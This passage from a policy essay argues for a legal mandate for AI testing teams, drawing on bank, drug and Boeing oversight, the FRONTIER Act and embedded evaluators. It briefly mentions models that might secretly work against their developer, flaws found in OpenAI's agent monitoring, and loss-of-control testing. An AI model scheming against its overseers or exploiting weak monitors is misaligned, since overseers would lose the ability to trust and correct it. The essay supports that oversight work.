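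An earlier study suggests a more worrying explanation. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks' holdings of new, untested derivatives soared after many of them had appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century. They think the officers favoured the derivatives in order to maximise returns for a given level of risk. They also suggest that managers on the trading desks policed their own behaviour less once somebody else was in charge of risk, an effect they call "organizational licensing". Pernell told the University of Toronto that the appointments had led to more of the risky behaviour that helped cause the crash of 2008.

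The same thing could happen at an AI developer. Engineers who know that a testing team will examine the model later may check it less carefully themselves. If that team lacks the time or authority to do its job, the company would then be worse off than with no team. The study covers a period before Dodd-Frank, so it is evidence about the effect of having a risk officer, not the effect of a legal duty to appoint one.

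JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy cost it $6 billion. The loss shows that a large bank can have both and still miss a serious problem. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) takes it as a sign that they don't make banks safer, but a single loss does not prove that, because we would also need to know about the losses they prevented.

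### Boeing: employees acting for the regulator

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the safety rules. But Boeing pays and manages these employees, and from 2009 it also selected them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

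The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the FAA representatives who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and lack of transparency, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

These employees had more formal authority than a typical AI tester, because the FAA could not certify an aircraft without findings like theirs. But their managers at Boeing controlled their careers and wanted the aircraft approved quickly. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each new representative and makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with representatives' work.

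The crashes show that legal authority can fail to protect employees from pressure when the regulator isn't watching closely. They don't show that the whole arrangement was a mistake, because flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, and the agency could hardly have hired enough engineers to do everything itself.

### Authority, inspection and penalties

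| | Drug quality units | Bank risk committees and officers | Boeing's FAA representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can reject a batch | Oversee risk, with no legal right to veto a deal | Could withhold findings needed for certification, but under pressure from managers |
| Inspection | Inspectors check procedures and who released each batch | Bank supervisors examine risk management | Too weak, according to the House committee |
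| Penalties | The company can lose the product, even if it is harmless | Fines and restrictions on business | Heaviest after the crashes |
| Outcome | Inspectors can catch a nominal unit | No measurable reduction in risk | Staff did not pass on a known hazard |

Authority seems to be the most important difference between the drug and bank rules. Large banks already face frequent inspections and heavy penalties. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing because of its poor risk management. But the Dodd-Frank requirement did not specify any decision that a bank could not take without the risk officer's consent. Boeing's case shows why inspection also matters. Its employees had the authority, but too few outsiders were checking how they used it.

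Penalties probably work best when they apply to releasing a product without the required approval, whether or not harm follows. A drug company can be punished for releasing a batch without its quality unit's consent even if no one has fallen ill. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a settlement with prosecutors over misleading the FAA about MCAS, but that was in 2021, after passengers had died.

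These inferences come from three industries that differ in many other ways, and only the bank case has a proper statistical comparison. Still, they suggest what a useful legal requirement for testing teams would contain. A developer could not release a model, or let its staff use it widely, without its testing team's written approval. The law would guarantee the team adequate computing power and full access to the model, much as drug companies must provide a laboratory. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the test records, and the company would be liable for a missing approval even if the model did no harm.

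This is harder for AI than for drugs for two reasons. A drug maker's quality unit can compare a batch with a written specification, but Anthropic's testers had no formula for deciding whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for new biological weapons. And an inspector could easily see that nobody had signed a model's approval, but would need considerable expertise to tell whether a signature was justified.

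The other difference is how much depends on each decision. A drug factory makes many batches, so rejecting one is a routine loss, but a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and delaying one can cost it over $100 million. In this respect, a tester who can block a release is more like a Boeing employee holding up a new aircraft than a chemist rejecting a batch of cream. She would need strong protection against her managers, and probably somebody at the regulator who would notice if she stopped objecting.

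The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five. It is plausible for a law that gives testers a defined power and provides inspectors who can check how they use it. A law that only required developers to have a team would be closer to the bank rule, and we should expect about as little from it.

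## The costs of a requirement and the alternatives to it

A testing team that can block a release, with inspectors checking how it uses that power, would cost developers much more than a team that exists in name only. Opponents of a mandate can reasonably ask whether it would be worth the cost, and whether some other rule would work better. Few people have argued directly against a team mandate, so the case against it is also reconstructed, mostly from debates about audits, licensing and transparency laws.

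### Objections about how companies would respond

Careful developers already have testers. A mandate is needed most at careless companies, but it might change least there, because they could hire a few testers, give them a title and ignore them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another "for real". He also can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

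If the law required written approval of each model, as the drug rules do for each batch, inspectors could expose a team that existed only on paper, but the requirement would not strengthen a weak team.

A second objection is that nobody knows the best way to organise testers. Within about two years, OpenAI has put its safety teams under a research lead, moved them out and moved them back. If the company is still experimenting, a legislature is unlikely to choose the right structure. A law from 2023 might have required a central team of human experts, just before models took over most of the behavioural testing. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. He says of perfect rules that "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom, 2026).

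The law could instead specify what testers must be able to do and let each company choose its own structure. But any rule on independence excludes some structures. If the law barred the testers' manager from also being responsible for training or launches, OpenAI's current structure would probably be illegal. That restriction is worth having only if divided loyalty does more harm than distance from the engineers, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is worse.

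People may also trust an approved model too much. In an earlier example, testers found half of all dangers and the company acted on 80% of their findings, so 60% of the dangers remained. If customers then drop their own checks and engineers become less careful, each remaining danger could do more harm. The benefit of testing disappears once the average harm per remaining danger rises by about 67% (1/0.6 − 1). Nobody knows whether people would relax that much, but the study of banks' risk officers suggests that some would. An approval should therefore list what the testers did not check, and the government should avoid calling it a certificate of safety.

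### Objections about who bears the cost

A testing team is largely a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a basic team costs $50 million a year, including computing power. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 10% for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them higher compliance costs, Lawfare reports. Exemptions also weaken safety, because a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on its developer's revenue.

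Open-weight developers can also argue that they earn little from a model anyone can download for free, and that they cannot control what people do with it. Both objections are fair, but the lack of control is also a good reason to test before release. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted a very large gap between open and closed models on one index of capability. A rule aimed at the most capable models would therefore not apply to most open-weight developers for now.

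The shortage of testers is a more serious problem. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. If a mandate led developers to hire away 10 of these 12 people, both teams would be nearly empty, and nonprofits and governments would struggle to match the companies' pay. But the leading developers already employ testers, so most of the new demand would come from companies with few or none. The other forms of regulation also need testers. Phasing in the mandate and letting companies share specialists would ease the shortage.

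Finally, a mandate could help competitors in countries without one. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the concern that if only American companies paused AI development, Chinese ones would catch up and the danger would come from their models instead. Testing delays companies much less than a pause would, but the length of the delay depends on what the mandate covers.

If the requirement adds two weeks to each major release and engineers keep working on the next model in the meantime, the company stays about two weeks behind where it would have been. But if the testers must also approve internal use, and each model helps to build the next, the delays add up to about 46 days a year for a company with a major release every 110 days. The objection about delay is therefore strongest against a rule on internal use, which is also the kind of rule that would have been most useful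 in July 2026.

A country can reduce the disadvantage by applying its rule to everyone who sells there, as the EU does. Stopping people from downloading an untested open-weight model from abroad would be much harder.

### Five alternatives

| Alternative | What access? | How early? | Who pays? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test, by any means | Whatever the developer gives its testers | Before release, or earlier if the law says so | Developer | Developer, unless a regulator has a separate power |
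| Licensed private verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Unredacted records and assessments, at any time | Continuously, including internal use | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Embedded evaluators | From a few models to nearly everything an internal risk assessor sees | During training | Varies; METR takes no money from AI companies | Developer |
| Government testing | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement provides | Mostly before release | Mostly taxpayers | Government, if the law allows it |
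| Liability | None until someone sues | After harm, though the threat works earlier | Developer or its insurer | A court, usually after harm |

A duty to test is the easiest of these to introduce, since the EU already has one. It avoids having to choose a structure, and a small company can meet it by hiring an outside firm. But a company could satisfy it without making anyone responsible for what happens between tests or giving anyone the power to stop a test.

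### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used a version of this idea in the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

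The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two main levels of duty for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations:

- A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.
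- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain an independent verification organisation, which judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

To get a licence, a verifier must give the Department of Commerce a plan that explains its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. If a verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a renewable final order. Breaking the order can cost the developer up to $10 million per violation per day.

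The bill defines a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model that would bring $100 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is only $50 billion. The government also has few ways to act before a danger is imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

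The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not require an internal testing team. Like SB 53, it requires a company's framework to cover its "internal governance practices". But a verifier assesses those practices and could report that the company's testers were too few or too weak. The bill would also replace the frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois, including Illinois's yearly audit.

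The main objection is that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this could give verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. For example, suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from a developer and has a 10% chance of losing that customer if its verdict is strict. A strict verdict then has an expected cost of $2 million a year. If a lenient verdict has a 0.5% chance of leading to a disaster that costs the verifier a licence worth $100 million, its expected cost is only $500,000.

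The bill addresses this by requiring the Department of Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if it seriously fails to follow its own plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if it loses its independence, even if no disaster has happened. If officials caught and punished leniency 5% of the time, its expected cost would rise to $5 million and strictness would be more profitable. Whether private verification works therefore depends largely on how closely the government watches the verifiers. Verifiers would be even less tempted to be lenient if the regulator assigned them and a levy on developers funded them.

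LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk stands to lose its own money. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $10 billion in insured damage. A fair premium would be at least $50 million a year. A testing team that halved the risk would save the company $25 million a year in premiums. But insurers have little history to use in estimating such risks, and the premium would not reflect damage above the policy's limit.

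A shortage of verifiers could also slow AI development. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse imagines a system with only three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for an appointment, in which "the shortage does the work a ban would have done". The bill limits this risk by requiring verification only for very large developers, but even they would face delays if verifiers were as scarce as biology testers.

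States have tried their own versions. Connecticut's pilot lets officials approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813 proposed to shield developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. LawAI wrote in August that the bill had failed this session, but a September report said that it had been signed. The bill shouldn't be treated as law unless the legislature's record confirms the signing.

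### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

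When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. A pilot that began in July gave outside evaluators much more access, but OpenAI still restricted what they could publish. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where the researchers saw internal code and documents and found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, but the public got only a broad summary. The researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed.

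Under an agreement announced on 15 October, Anthropic gives six people from METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

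METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded staff also do not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the step as a pilot, but objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

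OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November are narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives most of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm anything learned from employees unless Apollo can establish it independently |
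| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records of the run, within which METR sets its own priorities | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks with selected models, tests and results; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
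| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by examining how models work internally | Researchers placed at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly. These protections are useful, and the tasks address real weaknesses.

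But critics have good reason to think this is not the access Altman promised. According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work.

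OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, now calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other staff afraid to speak to evaluators. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

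Nobody in these programmes can stop a release, and a company that dislikes its evaluators can decline to renew their access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". A law could remove that pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of possible legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The list does not include internal testing teams, although Amodei's own company has one.

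### Government testing and liability

Developers do not pay government testers, but so far these testers have mostly depended on developers for access. OpenAI gives the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute early access under voluntary agreements, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Several American politicians want to make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the most powerful developers submit their models to the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants mandatory government review and considers third-party audits inadequate on their own. In June 2026, Amodei proposed combining third-party testing with government oversight. Qualified third parties would test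 for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model, as The Decoder reports.

Giving a government the power to block releases would make it clearest who can stop one. However, a test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training. The responsible agency would also need enough specialists to avoid becoming a bottleneck.

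Liability interferes least with how a company organises itself. A developer can choose any structure it likes and pays if it carelessly causes harm. But lawyers may see its test records only after the harm, and a disaster can cost more than the company is worth. California's suit against OpenAI could change the company's practices, but it came four months after the attack. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with safety laws, and thinks neither liability nor regulation is enough alone. That seems right, and it is a reason to oppose the legal shield in SB 813.

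### Why outsiders need capable insiders

An embedded evaluator needs someone inside the company to explain the training data, prepare a version of the model without refusals and fix the problems the evaluation finds. METR and Redwood could report the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI had to patch them, and the researchers did not verify the fixes. Verifiers and government testers also need this help from inside the company. Liability can operate without internal testers, but the company would then have to guess at the risks it was taking.

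SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI notes that the duty applies only to assessments someone has carried out, and that technical staff are much better placed than officials to know which assessments exist. A company that employs few testers may therefore have little to report.

The best reply from opponents is that companies will hire testers anyway if the outside checks are strict enough, just as a food safety law need not require a restaurant to employ a cleaner. This works if inspectors can recognise a dirty kitchen, but outsiders often can't tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did a poor job. That is the main reason to regulate the testers as well as the result.

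### A mandate in seven clauses

The following mandate is an illustration, assembled from rules and proposals already described.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies to anyone who offers AI models in the country, has trained one with more than 10^26 operations and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The regulator can raise or lower these limits. |
| Minimum function | A named head leads people who can test for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. The head must approve each model in writing before release or wide internal use. A tester with the power to stop a dangerous test is on call while it runs. |
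| Independence | The head does not report to anyone responsible for training or launch dates. Only a committee of the board can dismiss the head or overrule a refusal. |
| Access | Testers get the final model, partly trained versions, a version without refusal training, full logs and enough computing power. An executive who denies a request must give written reasons. |
| Reporting | Each approval says what the testers tried, how hard they tried and what they left out. The regulator gets a full copy and the public a redacted one. The company reports any overruled refusal within 72 hours. |
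| Inspection | Inspectors can visit without notice, rerun tests and question testers in private. |
| Penalty | The company pays 10% of its daily revenue, or $1 million if that is more, for each day it uses or sells a model without approval, even if the model does no harm. |

The coverage clause omits the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition because it would exempt a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. That bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model could escape the rules as training becomes cheaper. The clause is still hard on companies near its lower limit. A $50 million team would take up about 15% of annual development spending at a company that had spent $1 billion over three years, compared with 1.5% at one that had spent $10 billion. Companies below $10 billion should therefore be free to contract out the whole function if the contractors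 have the same access and powers as employees. The clause covers foreign companies that sell in the country, but not open weights from abroad.

The second clause does not specify a headcount or require a particular department, so a company could keep its biology testers beside its engineers and automate most of the work. To limit the delay to research, tests before internal use could focus on hacking and loss of control, since employees are less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon. The company's security staff, rather than the testers, should approve the containment of dangerous tests. These measures would not guarantee good judgement, and a tester with clear authority might also have let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June, but she would have been responsible for the decision.

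Under the third clause, the directors can overrule the testers but must do so openly. Some evidence suggests that a board committee can use such authority. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, Zico Kolter testified that the OpenAI safety and security committee he chairs had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback. The coalition notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests. The clause protects the head of testing better than the people below, whose careers still depend partly on colleagues who want to launch.

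The access and reporting clauses make it harder for a developer to hide that its testing team exists in name only. If testers asked for more computing power and an executive refused, the regulator could read the reasons. Publishing what the testers left out also reduces false assurance, although few customers will read it.

The penalty has to exceed what a company gains by ignoring its testers. In an earlier example, releasing a model two weeks late cost Anthropic about $128 million. The maximum fine for most violations of the FRONTIER Act is $1 million a day, which would total only $14 million over those two weeks if officials counted a single violation. A fine of 10% of revenue would be about $256 million, so waiting would cost less as long as the regulator was likely to notice the violation.

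A regulator could easily notice an unapproved release but would find it harder to recognise a careless approval. If 5% of a large set of test results were unsound, an inspector who reran 60 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But she would need the skill to recognise an unsound test, and people with that skill are already scarce. The regulator could appoint embedded evaluators to do some of this work and give them a legal right to stay at the company even if it disliked their findings.
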